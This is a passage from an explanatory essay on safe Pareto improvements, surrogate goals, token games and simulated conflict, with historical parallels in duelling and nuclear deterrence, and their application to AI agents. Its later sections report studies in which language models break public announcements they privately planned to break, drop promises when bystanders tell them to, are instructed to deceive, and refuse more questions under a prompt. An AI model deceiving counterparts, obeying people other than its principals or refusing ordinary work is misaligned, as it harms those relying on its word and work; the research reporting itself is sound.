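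| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with 5 chances in 12 that both dare and 7 in 12 that both swerve | Either player, by ignoring the draw |

Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. No payoff falls and most rise, and the two games have the same structure once Concede is gone. If the players would have crashed in the original game, they both announce Dare in the token game and get −2 instead of −9.

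The crash is much less harmful in the token game, but the players have no more reason to risk it, because the other stakes have shrunk in proportion. Compared with swerving, daring gains a player 2 in the original game and 1 in the token game if his opponent swerves, and loses him 10 and 5 if his opponent dares. In both games he should dare only if he thinks the chance that his opponent will dare is below one in six. If the players had softened the crash to −2 and left the other payoffs alone, he should have dared whenever he thought that chance was below two in five.

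### Who wants to break the promise

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players' commitments are binding. Without that assumption, their payoffs show where the trouble would start.

In three of the four outcomes, Player 2 gives up the whole prize and waits for his share. Player 1 then holds 8 and owes 3, 4 or 5. He owes the most when he has lost the token game, so the penalties for breaking the agreement must be worth at least 5 to him. If Player 2 expects Player 1 not to hand over the share, he will refuse to concede.

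The players can reduce this problem by changing the order. If Player 1 pays first and then dares, Player 2 can cheat by swerving instead of conceding, but gains only 1 by doing so. Player 1 can still refuse to pay and go back to the original game. This would gain him at most 2, if he had lost the token game and Player 2 then swerved in the real one. The promise that Player 1 will dare also matters, because if he had promised to swerve after two announcements of Swerve, Player 2 could dare and take 5 instead of the 4 he was due.

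If both players announce Dare and the draw requires a crash, each gets −9 but would get 1 by swerving alone, and if both swerved they would get 3 each. Both therefore have good reason to let each other off. But if they foresee this, announcing Dare never does worse than announcing Swerve and sometimes does better, so both will announce Dare and end up with 3. A player who would have won 5 in the original game is now worse off, so the improvement is no longer safe. The scheme works only if the players go through with the crash even though neither wants it by then.

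Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe another scheme that would make such mercy harder, though they propose it for a different purpose. The game is ordinary Chicken, with the same payoffs but no Concede. Before playing, the two players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both announce Dare and nothing otherwise. They promise to avoid a real crash whatever they announce, and to settle up so that each gets the payoff the original game assigns to those announcements. After two Dares, for instance, they could both swerve, get 3 each and pay the outsider 12 each, which leaves them with −9. An outsider who thinks each player will announce Dare one time in six values the contract at two thirds of a point. The players split that price as their gain. Nobody crashes, and after two Dares the players can't forgive each other, because they owe the outsider 24. The outsider would profit from two Dares,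 so the scheme also requires that the outsider can't influence the players.

Token games have a clear advantage over surrogate goals because they are easier to verify. In the 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that onlookers can check afterwards whether someone made a promised payment or took a promised action, so courts can enforce such promises and breaking them can damage a reputation. Cryptographic methods can show that a draw was fair. But to check that a delegate really has a new goal, an observer has to understand how the delegate makes decisions, which may be impossible if the delegate is a person or a committee.

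### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study delegates that are computer programs able to read each other's code. Each principal submits a program without knowing which one the other has chosen. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default, and works in four steps:

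1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do to each other.
3. If the result would be wasteful, it looks up which better outcome each program proposes instead.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in that outcome. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

Simulated conflict is one use of this. In the running example, two sides dispute $100, and a war would cost each $20. Suppose side A demands $70, side B demands $60, and both would fight if refused. Renegotiating versions of their programs make the same demands and also fail to agree, but then simulate the war and give the money to the simulated winner. The winner gets $100 instead of the $80 a real war would have left it, and the loser gets nothing instead of losing $20. If the simulation picks the side that would really have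 won, each side is $20 better off.

If the simulation matches only the odds of each outcome of the war, it is a lottery, and the gain holds on average. The sides also have to agree on what to simulate, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' work, a loser can't rebel because the programs can't depart from their own code. A loser who could rebel would be in the same position as the loser of the coin toss, for whom fighting was worth $30.

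### Why each side would join

An arrangement that benefits both sides can still fail because each fears that its willingness to join will count against it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this needn't happen if each player is sure that the other won't punish renegotiation. This means that when the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other player's program must respond to a renegotiation program just as it would have responded to that program's default. A player who adds renegotiation then gets the same result as before if it fails and at least as good a result if it succeeds, so adding it can't leave the player worse off, however likely it is to succeed.

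They think this belief is reasonable because punishing a program that behaves exactly like its default would be pointless. DiGiovanni is more cautious in a later research agenda. An opponent might check only whether a program uses SPIs at all, without studying the rest of it. If such programs tend to belong to people who dislike conflict, the opponent could decide to bargain harder against all of them. The proof also assumes that the players commit independently, and the agenda leaves open what happens if one of them commits first and announces it. Each side will also want to know that the other has not raised its demands because a failed negotiation has become less harmful, a condition DiGiovanni calls participation independence.

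### Choosing among improvements

Two programs can both be written to renegotiate and still propose different outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues use the example of two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its own principal's favourite slot and then propose the same slot again in the renegotiation, which would leave them with the same disagreement. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

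To reduce it, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They argue that, under similar assumptions about punishment, each player will be willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee both players at least the worst payoff they could each get from an efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player, so the two will at least meet.

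The guarantee protects players only from conflicts that are worse than surrender, though these are also the conflicts that most worry the Center on Long-Term Risk. When two sides divide $100, one efficient outcome gives everything to the opponent, so the guaranteed minimum for each side is zero. A war that costs each side $20 is worth $30 to each, which is already above the minimum, so the guarantee doesn't prevent it. If the war cost each side $70 instead, it would be worth −$20 to each, and the guarantee would raise both to zero.

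The argument also has a flaw that DiGiovanni acknowledges in the agenda. The published program makes its fallback offer unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. He expects a conditional offer to fix this but has not yet confirmed it.

Some kinds of SPI give players less to disagree about than others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player and compared several methods. Allowing the players to pay each other made token-game SPIs available much more often, but also tended to make choosing among them harder, since the players could argue about how to divide the gains. Methods that change the delegates' goals, as surrogate goals do, tended to make the choice easier.

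### The gap in the theoretical justification

DiGiovanni summarises a different weakness, which Oesterheld has pointed out in his own theory. The proof that a surrogate goal is safe compares it only with a delegate that pursues the principal's real goals. Bob has other options, such as telling his agent to refuse every threat.

With the earlier figures, a surrogate goal costs Bob $200 on average each time Alice makes a threat. If he instead refuses all threats, he loses nothing if this stops Alice from making them, and $1,000 if she goes ahead anyway. He should therefore refuse if he thinks the chance of her going ahead is below one in five. Choosing between a surrogate goal and refusal thus requires him to predict how Alice will respond, but SPIs are attractive largely because they are supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

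The work on renegotiation is one attempt to close the gap. Any program can serve as the default, including one that refuses every demand, so Bob would not have to choose between a hard line and an SPI. Oesterheld also thinks it important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other commitment about bargaining. If Bob decides how stubborn to be when he already knows that only Alice's money will burn, he has no reason to give in. An agent with the surrogate goal does have something to lose, so it will weigh her threat much as Bob would have weighed the original one. Alice therefore has more reason to accept the arrangement if Bob leaves that decision to the agent.

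### Tests in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to threats in the way a surrogate goal requires. They wrote and corrected 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a pointless version, with a threat that shouldn't influence anyone, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

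They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step scaffold, meaning ordinary code that calls the model several times, first asked it whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second call rewrote the threat as the corresponding default threat. A third call, which contained no mention of surrogate goals, asked for a response.
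- A variant of the scaffold used a model with extra training for the rewriting step.
- Fine-tuning trained the model itself to answer surrogate threats as it had answered default ones.

The main measure was the difference between how often the original model gave in to the default threat and how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario, squared the difference and averaged over scenarios. With so few samples, random variation would produce an average squared difference of 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points, even if both models had a 50% chance of giving in. They corrected for this, which left some estimates slightly below zero. A true value of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 points.

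Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the scaffold was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the scaffold had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios, banknotes were at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, so the model should have behaved as it did before. The scaffold changed its choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model could reason step by step, and by more than 10 when it had to answer without reasoning. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, while the scaffold and fine-tuning had little or no effect.

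The scaffold's design explains most of this. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original question unchanged, so only a mistaken detection can alter its answer. When there is such a threat, the model that decides whether to give in receives only the translated version, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless. On these results the scaffold is the best of the four methods overall, even though fine-tuning did slightly better on the main measure.

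The paper appeared in April 2026 but tested old models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused to translate many of the threats, so the scaffold produced usable answers with it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better, which would narrow the scaffold's lead. DiGiovanni reports in the 2026 agenda that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, though he calls this evidence anecdotal.

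The behaviour the methods had to copy was also partly artificial. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore added long instructions about which threats to take seriously. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to a burning banknote would be.

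The study tested how models respond to threats, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat. Alice never chose between advertisements and burning money. A model scores well in the tests if it shows no concern for burning money until someone uses it as a threat, which is the behaviour behind Baumann's second obstacle. A threatener who watched such a model would see little sign of the surrogate goal. She might learn more by reading the scaffold's code, but she would also need to know that Bob was running it.

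## Whether cheaper conflict brings more conflict

Bob's surrogate goal saves him money as long as both sides bargain as they did before. But he now knows that if a negotiation fails, Alice will only burn her own banknotes, which costs him nothing. He may tell his agent to refuse more often, and Alice may raise her demands or make threats she once thought too risky. Economists call this moral hazard. People insured against a loss take less care to avoid it. If disputes become common enough, they cancel out the saving on each one.

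### Merchants and bandits

Vojta Kovarik, who has examined objections to SPIs, illustrates the problem with a caravan carrying $10 of goods through a forest. The merchant's crew and the bandits each need $1 of food. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they can forage, so they end up with 0 and the merchant with 9. If they attack with real weapons and the caravan gives in, the commotion ruins $2 of goods. The two sides split the other $8 and have 3 each after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, leaving each with −2.

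Now suppose the bandits switch to harmless weapons and the caravan treats them as real. If the caravan gives in, nothing is lost and each side gets 4. If it resists, the merchant keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits get nothing and still have to pay for their food.

| Merchant's instruction (his payoff first) | Real weapons | Harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

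For any given instruction to the caravan, both sides do better with harmless weapons. Switching to them is still not an SPI, because the merchant chooses the instruction and his best choice depends on the weapons. Against real weapons he should order the caravan to give in, which gets him 3 rather than −2. Against harmless ones he should order it to resist, which gets him 9 rather than 4. The bandits earn 1 more with harmless weapons whatever the caravan does, so they switch. The merchant then gets 9, and the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they would have had if nobody had thought of harmless weapons.

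The merchant should resist once he expects more than half of bandits to carry harmless weapons, even if he can't be sure which kind he will meet. If the share is s, resisting is worth 11s − 2 to him and giving in is worth 3 + s. Caravans that resist then bring home more money, so if merchants copy whoever is doing well, resistance will spread without anyone planning it. Kovarik adds that a merchant might come to favour tougher captains without realising why.

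Bandits who foresee this may refuse the substitute. If the merchant sees them commit to real weapons before he gives his orders, he will tell the caravan to give in, and the bandits will get 3. Both sides then miss the chance to get 4 each. Bandits who expect to meet the same merchants indefinitely can do better by carrying harmless weapons as long as caravans give in as before, and going back to real ones after any resistance.

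The bandits can also leave to farm. In Kovarik's example, farming is worth 1 to them, which is better than robbery once more than three in five caravans resist harmless weapons. The merchants then keep 9. But Kovarik also considers replacing the bandits with rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters. If the rangers leave to farm, they get 1, but a merchant who sends a caravan loses 1, so he stays at home and gets 0. Both are worse off than with real weapons, when each got 3.

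### Paid lawyers and toy guns

Oesterheld responds by giving the decision to someone who still has a reason to fear failure. Two parties could each send a lawyer to bargain for them and sign a contract that ties the lawyers' pay only to the payoffs of the substitute game. The lawyers may know that the harm is fake. In the forest, the merchant would pay his captain as if all weapons were real, so a captain who resisted and brought home a full cargo would lose as much pay as if the fight had destroyed it. Even if the merchant begged him to resist, the captain would have good reason to refuse.

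The contract doesn't control which lawyer the client hires. If failure has become less harmful, the client can bargain harder by picking a more aggressive lawyer, without breaking any promise. Oesterheld acknowledges this, but doubts that clients can easily tell how aggressive different lawyers are, and notes that many would use their usual one. Kovarik suspects people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

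Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that the caravan can commit, without the bandits' agreement, to treating toy guns as real ones. Anyone hit by a foam dart will play dead until the robbery is over, and the caravan will resist toy guns exactly as often as real ones. If the bandits keep using real guns, the caravan is no worse off. If they can recognise committed caravans, they can use toy guns on those and real guns on the rest, so the committed caravans should do better than their rivals.

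However, toy guns may attract more bandits, as may any surrogate threat that is easy to make. The method also works only for harm that the bandits do to apply pressure. A toy version of the goods would be no use to them, because they want the goods for their own sake.

Shah and Kovarik eventually traced their disagreement to the difference between two similar promises a merchant might make. The weaker promise is to respond to toy guns as he responds to real ones. If nearly all bandits carry toys, he can keep this promise and still order his caravan to resist everyone, because he loses less to the occasional real gun than he gains by resisting the toys. The stronger promise is to work out what he would do if all guns were real, and then do that. Shah thinks bandits should switch to toy guns only in return for the stronger promise. Kovarik agrees that it would solve the problem, but doesn't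 see how a merchant could make it, since once toy guns are common, it is hard to say how he would have behaved without them. Kovarik finds such promises more realistic for very powerful AI systems.

### Demands that don't depend on the substitute

DiGiovanni offers working definitions of two conditions that a counterpart might want an agent to meet before it joins an SPI:

- **Participation independence:** the agent's demands are the same as they would be if its counterpart had refused the SPI.
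- **Foreknowledge independence:** the agent's demands are the same as they would be if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would refuse.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60 per cent of whatever is in dispute whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the counterpart would refuse. It demands more because it hopes the SPI will make any conflict less harmful. If the counterpart refuses the SPI and demands 50 per cent, the demands add up to 110 per cent and a real conflict may follow. Had the agent known, the demands would have added up to 100 per cent, leaving nothing to fight over.

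The merchant who orders his caravan to resist everyone is in the same position. He resists real guns as well as toys, so his behaviour does not depend on participation. But he would have given in if he had known he would meet a real gun.

The argument for participation independence is that if an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins, the counterpart can't weaken its own bargaining position by joining. DiGiovanni points out that this condition holds when both sides choose their programs independently, because neither can react to the other's choice. Choosing independently doesn't guarantee foreknowledge independence, since each side can still guess what the other will do and set its demands accordingly.

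DiGiovanni is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, and leaves open whether counterparts would insist on it. Its main benefit is that adding an SPI to an agent could not make the agent more likely to fight opponents that don't use SPIs. But foreknowledge independence may be much harder to achieve, because it also covers decisions made long before bargaining starts. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who will hand his resources to an AI in twenty years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because he knows he will use surrogate goals.

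### How deadly a duel should be

Duellists could choose how dangerous their substitute for fighting was. American duellists in the early nineteenth century mostly used smooth-bore flintlock pistols, which were inaccurate and often misfired, although gunsmiths had known how to make rifled barrels for centuries. Ahn, Shea and Sandford (2023) argue in *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* that poor weapons made the duel work better.

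In their model, two rivals compete for public esteem, as candidates for office do. Each decides how much to libel the other, and either may then issue a challenge. Refusing a challenge is so damaging that nobody does it. A duel removes part of the effect of both men's libels, but it may kill them. If a man's true standing is θ and his rival spreads an amount l of libel, the public sees a standing of

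**θ(1 − γl/(1 + l))**

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how effective libel is. A duel reduces the loss by a fraction α.

Suppose, with invented figures, that θ is 100, γ is 0.5 and l is 1. The libel lowers the man's standing to 75. If α is 0.8, a duel restores it to 95. If we ignore the duel's effect on his rival, a man who counts death as a loss of 400 points would accept up to a 5 per cent chance of dying to regain those 20 points. At a 10 per cent chance he would put up with the insult, and a rival who knew this could safely libel him.

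Ahn and colleagues worked through a numerical example in which the chance of dying in a duel ranged from zero to 10.4 per cent. As it rose from zero, men libelled each other less, though some died in duels. As it rose further, they became reluctant to issue challenges, so there were fewer deaths per dispute but more libel. An intermediate range of danger was best, because for any level outside it, some level within it gave the same number of deaths with less libel.

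Safer duels may therefore bring more duels and fewer insults, because a man willing to respond is riskier to insult. In Kovarik's forest, too, safer resistance eventually drives the bandits away. Whether safer conflict encourages disputes depends partly on whether it helps the person who starts one more than the person who has to respond.

To support the model, Ahn and colleagues collected 130 newspaper reports of duels and challenges from the first half of the 1860s. Somebody died in 27 per cent of them. An 1836 estimate that one duellist in 14 was killed implies a much lower rate, with deaths in at most one duel in seven. Newspapers probably preferred to report the deadly ones. Reports that mentioned duelling pistols were 11 percentage points more likely to describe an actual fight than a peaceful settlement. This fits the idea that people fight more readily with poor weapons, but 53 per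 cent of reports did not specify a weapon, and a reporter had little reason to mention one if the men had settled beforehand. The reports can't test the central claim about libel, because they don't cover insults that nobody answered.

Some older Irish figures from the historian James Kelly are more useful here. Ahn and colleagues use them to estimate how deadly different weapons were. The figures imply that someone died in about 11 per cent of pistol duels and 79 per cent of sword duels. Dividing Kelly's totals by the number of years shows what happened as pistols replaced swords.

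| | 1716–1750 | 1751–1770 |
|---|---|---|
| Duels fought with pistols | 27% | 81% |
| Recorded duels per year | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Deaths per duel | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Deaths per year | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Duels became much less deadly but more than twice as common, so almost as many men died each year as before. Part of the increase in duels may only reflect missing records, because harmless duels from the earlier period are the most likely to have gone unrecorded. This problem affects the death count less, since deaths are harder to overlook.

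### Small wars between nuclear powers

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described a similar problem with nuclear weapons, which is now called the stability-instability paradox. He wrote that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance" (quoted in Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021, *No paradox here?*). If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a small conventional one.

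Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a border raid and lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. If one raid in 500 led to nuclear war, the expected loss would be 20 and the raid would not be worthwhile. If one in 2,000 did, the expected loss would be 5 and the raid would be worthwhile. Raids become less risky because they are less likely to lead to nuclear war, even though nuclear war would be as terrible as before.

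Statistical tests of the paradox have produced conflicting results. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states had much lower odds of war but took more risks in less intense disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in a reanalysis titled *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found no significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear pairs in either wars or lower-level conflict. They contrast this with earlier work implying that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. In an article about the replication, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the size of that effect to a computational error.

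The results for small conflicts differ largely because Bell and Miller adjusted for how much each pair of countries had fought before acquiring nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought several wars by then. Without that adjustment, conflict that comes from an older rivalry may look like an effect of the weapons.

Bailo and Goldsmith think both analyses used poor comparisons. On their scale of conflict, which runs up to 7, nuclear pairs average 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. But most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which had little reason to fight. For three nuclear pairs (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States), Bailo and Goldsmith instead used a weighted mixture of other pairs to estimate how much conflict there would have been without the weapons. Only one of the three showed the increase in conflict that the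 paradox predicts.

Case studies have a different weakness, since researchers tend to choose countries that fought. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* argues from conflicts in 2025 that nuclear weapons encourage limited conventional attacks, but those conflicts alone can't show how many would have happened without nuclear weapons. Motives are also hard to establish. Bailo and Goldsmith describe two specialists who disagree about whether concern for world opinion or Pakistan's nuclear weapons held India back in the 1999 Kargil War, a year after the nuclear tests.

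The question may also have been too narrow, because Snyder wrote about how stable a nuclear balance was, not just whether both states had the bomb. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares nuclear-armed states and argues that conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This comparison is closer to Snyder's claim, and it suggests that some risk of nuclear war does restrain conventional fighting.

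Nuclear rivals may also fight in ways that earlier studies didn't count. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found such conflict significantly more common between nuclear-armed states. They think earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked indirect conflict. If so, a substitute for fighting could look successful in a count of direct clashes while the parties still harm each other indirectly.

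The paradox seems plausible but unproven. The tests give little reason to expect that removing the worst outcome always leads to much more fighting.

### How much more conflict is too much

Total harm may fall even if making disputes less harmful also makes them more frequent. If a substitute reduces the average harm per dispute from k₀ to k₁, total harm falls as long as the number of disputes grows by a factor of less than k₀/k₁.

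With the earlier figures, Bob lost an average of $800 for each default threat and $200 for each surrogate threat, so he is better off unless threats become more than four times as common. Failed threats now cost him nothing, but the limit is only four because he still loses the market whenever his agent gives in.

In the recorded Irish duels, deaths per duel fell by a factor of about 2.5 while duels became about 2.4 times as common, so total deaths stayed roughly the same. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, halving the harm from each injury makes fights four times as common, which doubles the total harm.

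If a substitute sometimes collapses, far fewer extra disputes are enough to cancel its savings. In the running example, a war over $100 costs the two sides $40 between them. Suppose a simulated war costs them $2. If both sides always honoured the result, they could have up to 20 times as many disputes before they were worse off. If one simulation in ten led to a real war, the average cost would be $6 and the limit would fall to about 6.7. If half of them did, the limit would be about 1.8, and making the simulation free would raise it only to 2, so reliability would matter far more than cheapness.

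Harm can increase even if the number of disputes does not. In Kovarik's forest, compared with a robbery with harmless weapons, one with real weapons destroys an extra $2 if the caravan gives in and an extra $12 if it resists. When all weapons were real, caravans gave in, so the extra loss was $2 per robbery. If merchants start to resist because harmless weapons have become common, the average loss will be higher than before if more than one bandit in six still carries real weapons. Yet merchants gain by resisting as long as fewer than half of the bandits carry real weapons. For example, if 30 per cent do, a merchant who resists gets an average payoff of 5.7, up from 3, while the average extra loss per robbery rises from $2 to $3.60.

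## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

The bandits and merchants in Kovarik's forest would have the same payoffs whether they were people or computer programs. But human and animal substitutes for fighting held partly because of facts that a table of payoffs leaves out. A duellist had one face and one name, and nobody could retrain a losing champion overnight. A company can copy, edit or delete an AI agent whenever it likes, which affects nearly every term in the honouring condition.

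### Who has to accept the result

In a substitute contest, the loser has to accept the result. With a surrogate goal, the threatener has to accept it instead. Suppose Alice threatens to burn $100, Bob's agent refuses, and she burns the money. Bob's business is still intact, so she may be tempted to threaten the advertisements after all.

She could also threaten Bob again after a failed advertising campaign, but she would have less to threaten him with. Suppose the first campaign does $1,000 of damage and a second would add only $400, because the customers who believe such advertisements have already left. The agent would then give in less readily to the second threat. After a burning, by contrast, the whole $1,000 is still at risk. To leave Alice's prospects as they would have been, the agent would have to respond to the new threat as if the first campaign had already happened. Concession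 equivalence compares a single surrogate threat with a single default threat, so it doesn't specify what the agent should do here. Alice could remedy this by promising, when she makes the threat, to drop the demand once the money has burned. Iran did something similar in 2025 when it matched the number of American bombs to show that it had finished.

Simulated conflict still depends on the loser accepting the result, but when an AI delegate loses, both the delegate and its principal must accept it. Even if the delegate can't depart from its code, its principal can retrain, replace or ignore it, and has the same reason to fight as the loser of the coin toss. A delegate's reliability is useless if somebody else decides whether to fight, just as Enga elders could not keep the peace once young men with rifles decided on war.

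The principals therefore need to put the stake out of their reach before the simulation starts. If they are disputing money, each can deposit it with a third party that pays the simulated winner. They can't deposit a market or a coastline, so in those disputes they may have to guarantee the loser enough compensation to make a real war unattractive.

Someone may also talk a delegate out of its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in group chats, where only the person who received a promise should be able to release the agent from it. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all models resumed one when a bystander said to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) points out that an agent may also promise something it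 has no means of doing in its deployment, or may no longer be running when the promise falls due. A promise that matters should therefore bind the principal as well as the agent.

### Reading code and reading dispositions

Agents made of ordinary code can let each other read that code, which duellists could not do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can make use of this. The test used 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each model read a program and predicted whether, against an opponent that always cooperated, the program would cooperate ten times in a row.

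The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and informative class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 per cent of the time, so it was evidently following the code's logic. But even at best it misjudged about one program in eight, and the test was fairly easy because the opponent never did anything provocative.

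In a second experiment, agents all running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive when it would benefit them, but these agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

Researchers can prove how short, exact programs will behave instead of predicting it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves how every pair of eight programs that read each other's code would play, and software checks each step of the proofs. People wrote some of the proofs and an AI agent wrote the others.

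Most of a language model's behaviour comes from a neural network, a set of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how the model will respond to a threat. An opponent can read the agent's written instructions without learning whether the network will follow them. Alice could instead test a copy of the agent. In the earlier example, burning money stops being worthwhile for her if the agent gives in to 39 per cent of surrogate threats and 40 per cent of default ones. To measure that difference to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, she would need about 18,000 trials of each kind of threat. If Bob let her burn $75 instead of $100, she could tolerate a gap of four points and would need only about 1,150 trials of each. She would still have to trust that the agent behaves the same in tests as in a real dispute.

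This difficulty is a reason to prefer promises that people can check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think outsiders can hardly enforce any other kind. Their simplest example is disarmament, a promise not to take a particular action. In another example, two countries dispute a sea route opened by melting ice, and each can assert its claim with warships or with an announcement. Anyone can see whether the warships sail without knowing what either government wants.

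| Design | Who must accept an unwelcome result | What to verify beforehand | What others can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | The threatener, after a harmless execution | That the delegate takes surrogate threats seriously | Whether the threatener stopped |
| Token game | A player who owes a payment or an unwelcome action | That the promises are enforceable | Payments and actions |
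| Simulated conflict | The losing delegate and its principal | That the simulation is fair | Whether the loser gave up the stake |

Surrogate goals may still have the advantage of being easier to verify. A counterpart wants to know that an agent isn't bargaining harder because an SPI has made conflict less harmful, which depends on how the agent would have bargained without the SPI. DiGiovanni wonders whether a principal could avoid having to prove this by giving the AI a surrogate goal and then letting the AI make every decision. The counterpart would then need to verify only the change of goal. This would help if goals are easier to inspect than hypothetical behaviour, but nobody knows yet whether they are.

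AI systems and people may also lack the shared background behind many human rules. Goldstein notes that states at war can limit the fighting by sparing civilians, cities or prisoners because both sides have them. An AI system at war with people may have no civilians, cities or territory, so there may be no limit that both sides would think of without discussion. They would then have to write their rules out in full, which Sparta and Argos failed to do.

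### What language models do with their promises

A token game consists of announcements, so it matters whether agents treat announcements as binding. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the rules of six games and an announcement of what each player would do. Each model then chose its real action in private. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, and most models' written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have regarded them as their own.

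*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that weakness. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then acted. After seeing the results, it rated how much it trusted each of the others. The researchers ran every combination of game and group 20 times. When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game.

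| Model | Game with fewest broken announcements | Game with most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0.0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had already included more than 90 per cent of the breaches in their private plans. But not all broken announcements were selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits the bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and earned 2.00 each, the same as if everyone had been openly selfish. Llama agents broke their word just as often, but they announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99.

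Models sometimes broke fewer announcements as they gained experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 per cent in the second and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. GPT-5.2 broke more over time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, rising from 10 per cent to more than 30. When different models played together, some treated announcements as binding and others did not. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

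These figures don't show that language models are unable to keep agreements. The models gave up nothing by making an announcement and nobody enforced it, so the honouring condition predicts many breaches, especially in the games that the models played only once. Two of the three models had their lowest rate of breaches in Weakest Link, which pays everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, so a player has little to gain by misleading the others. A token game between such agents needs penalties outside the game, and agents from different companies need an explicit statement of which announcements bind them.

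### One decisive conflict

Many of the rivals in earlier sections expected to meet again. The prospect of future dealings should also restrain AI agents if those dealings are worth enough. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with three other ways of getting agents to cooperate. They tested six language models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. When the models played only once, without any of the other three methods, they all defected.

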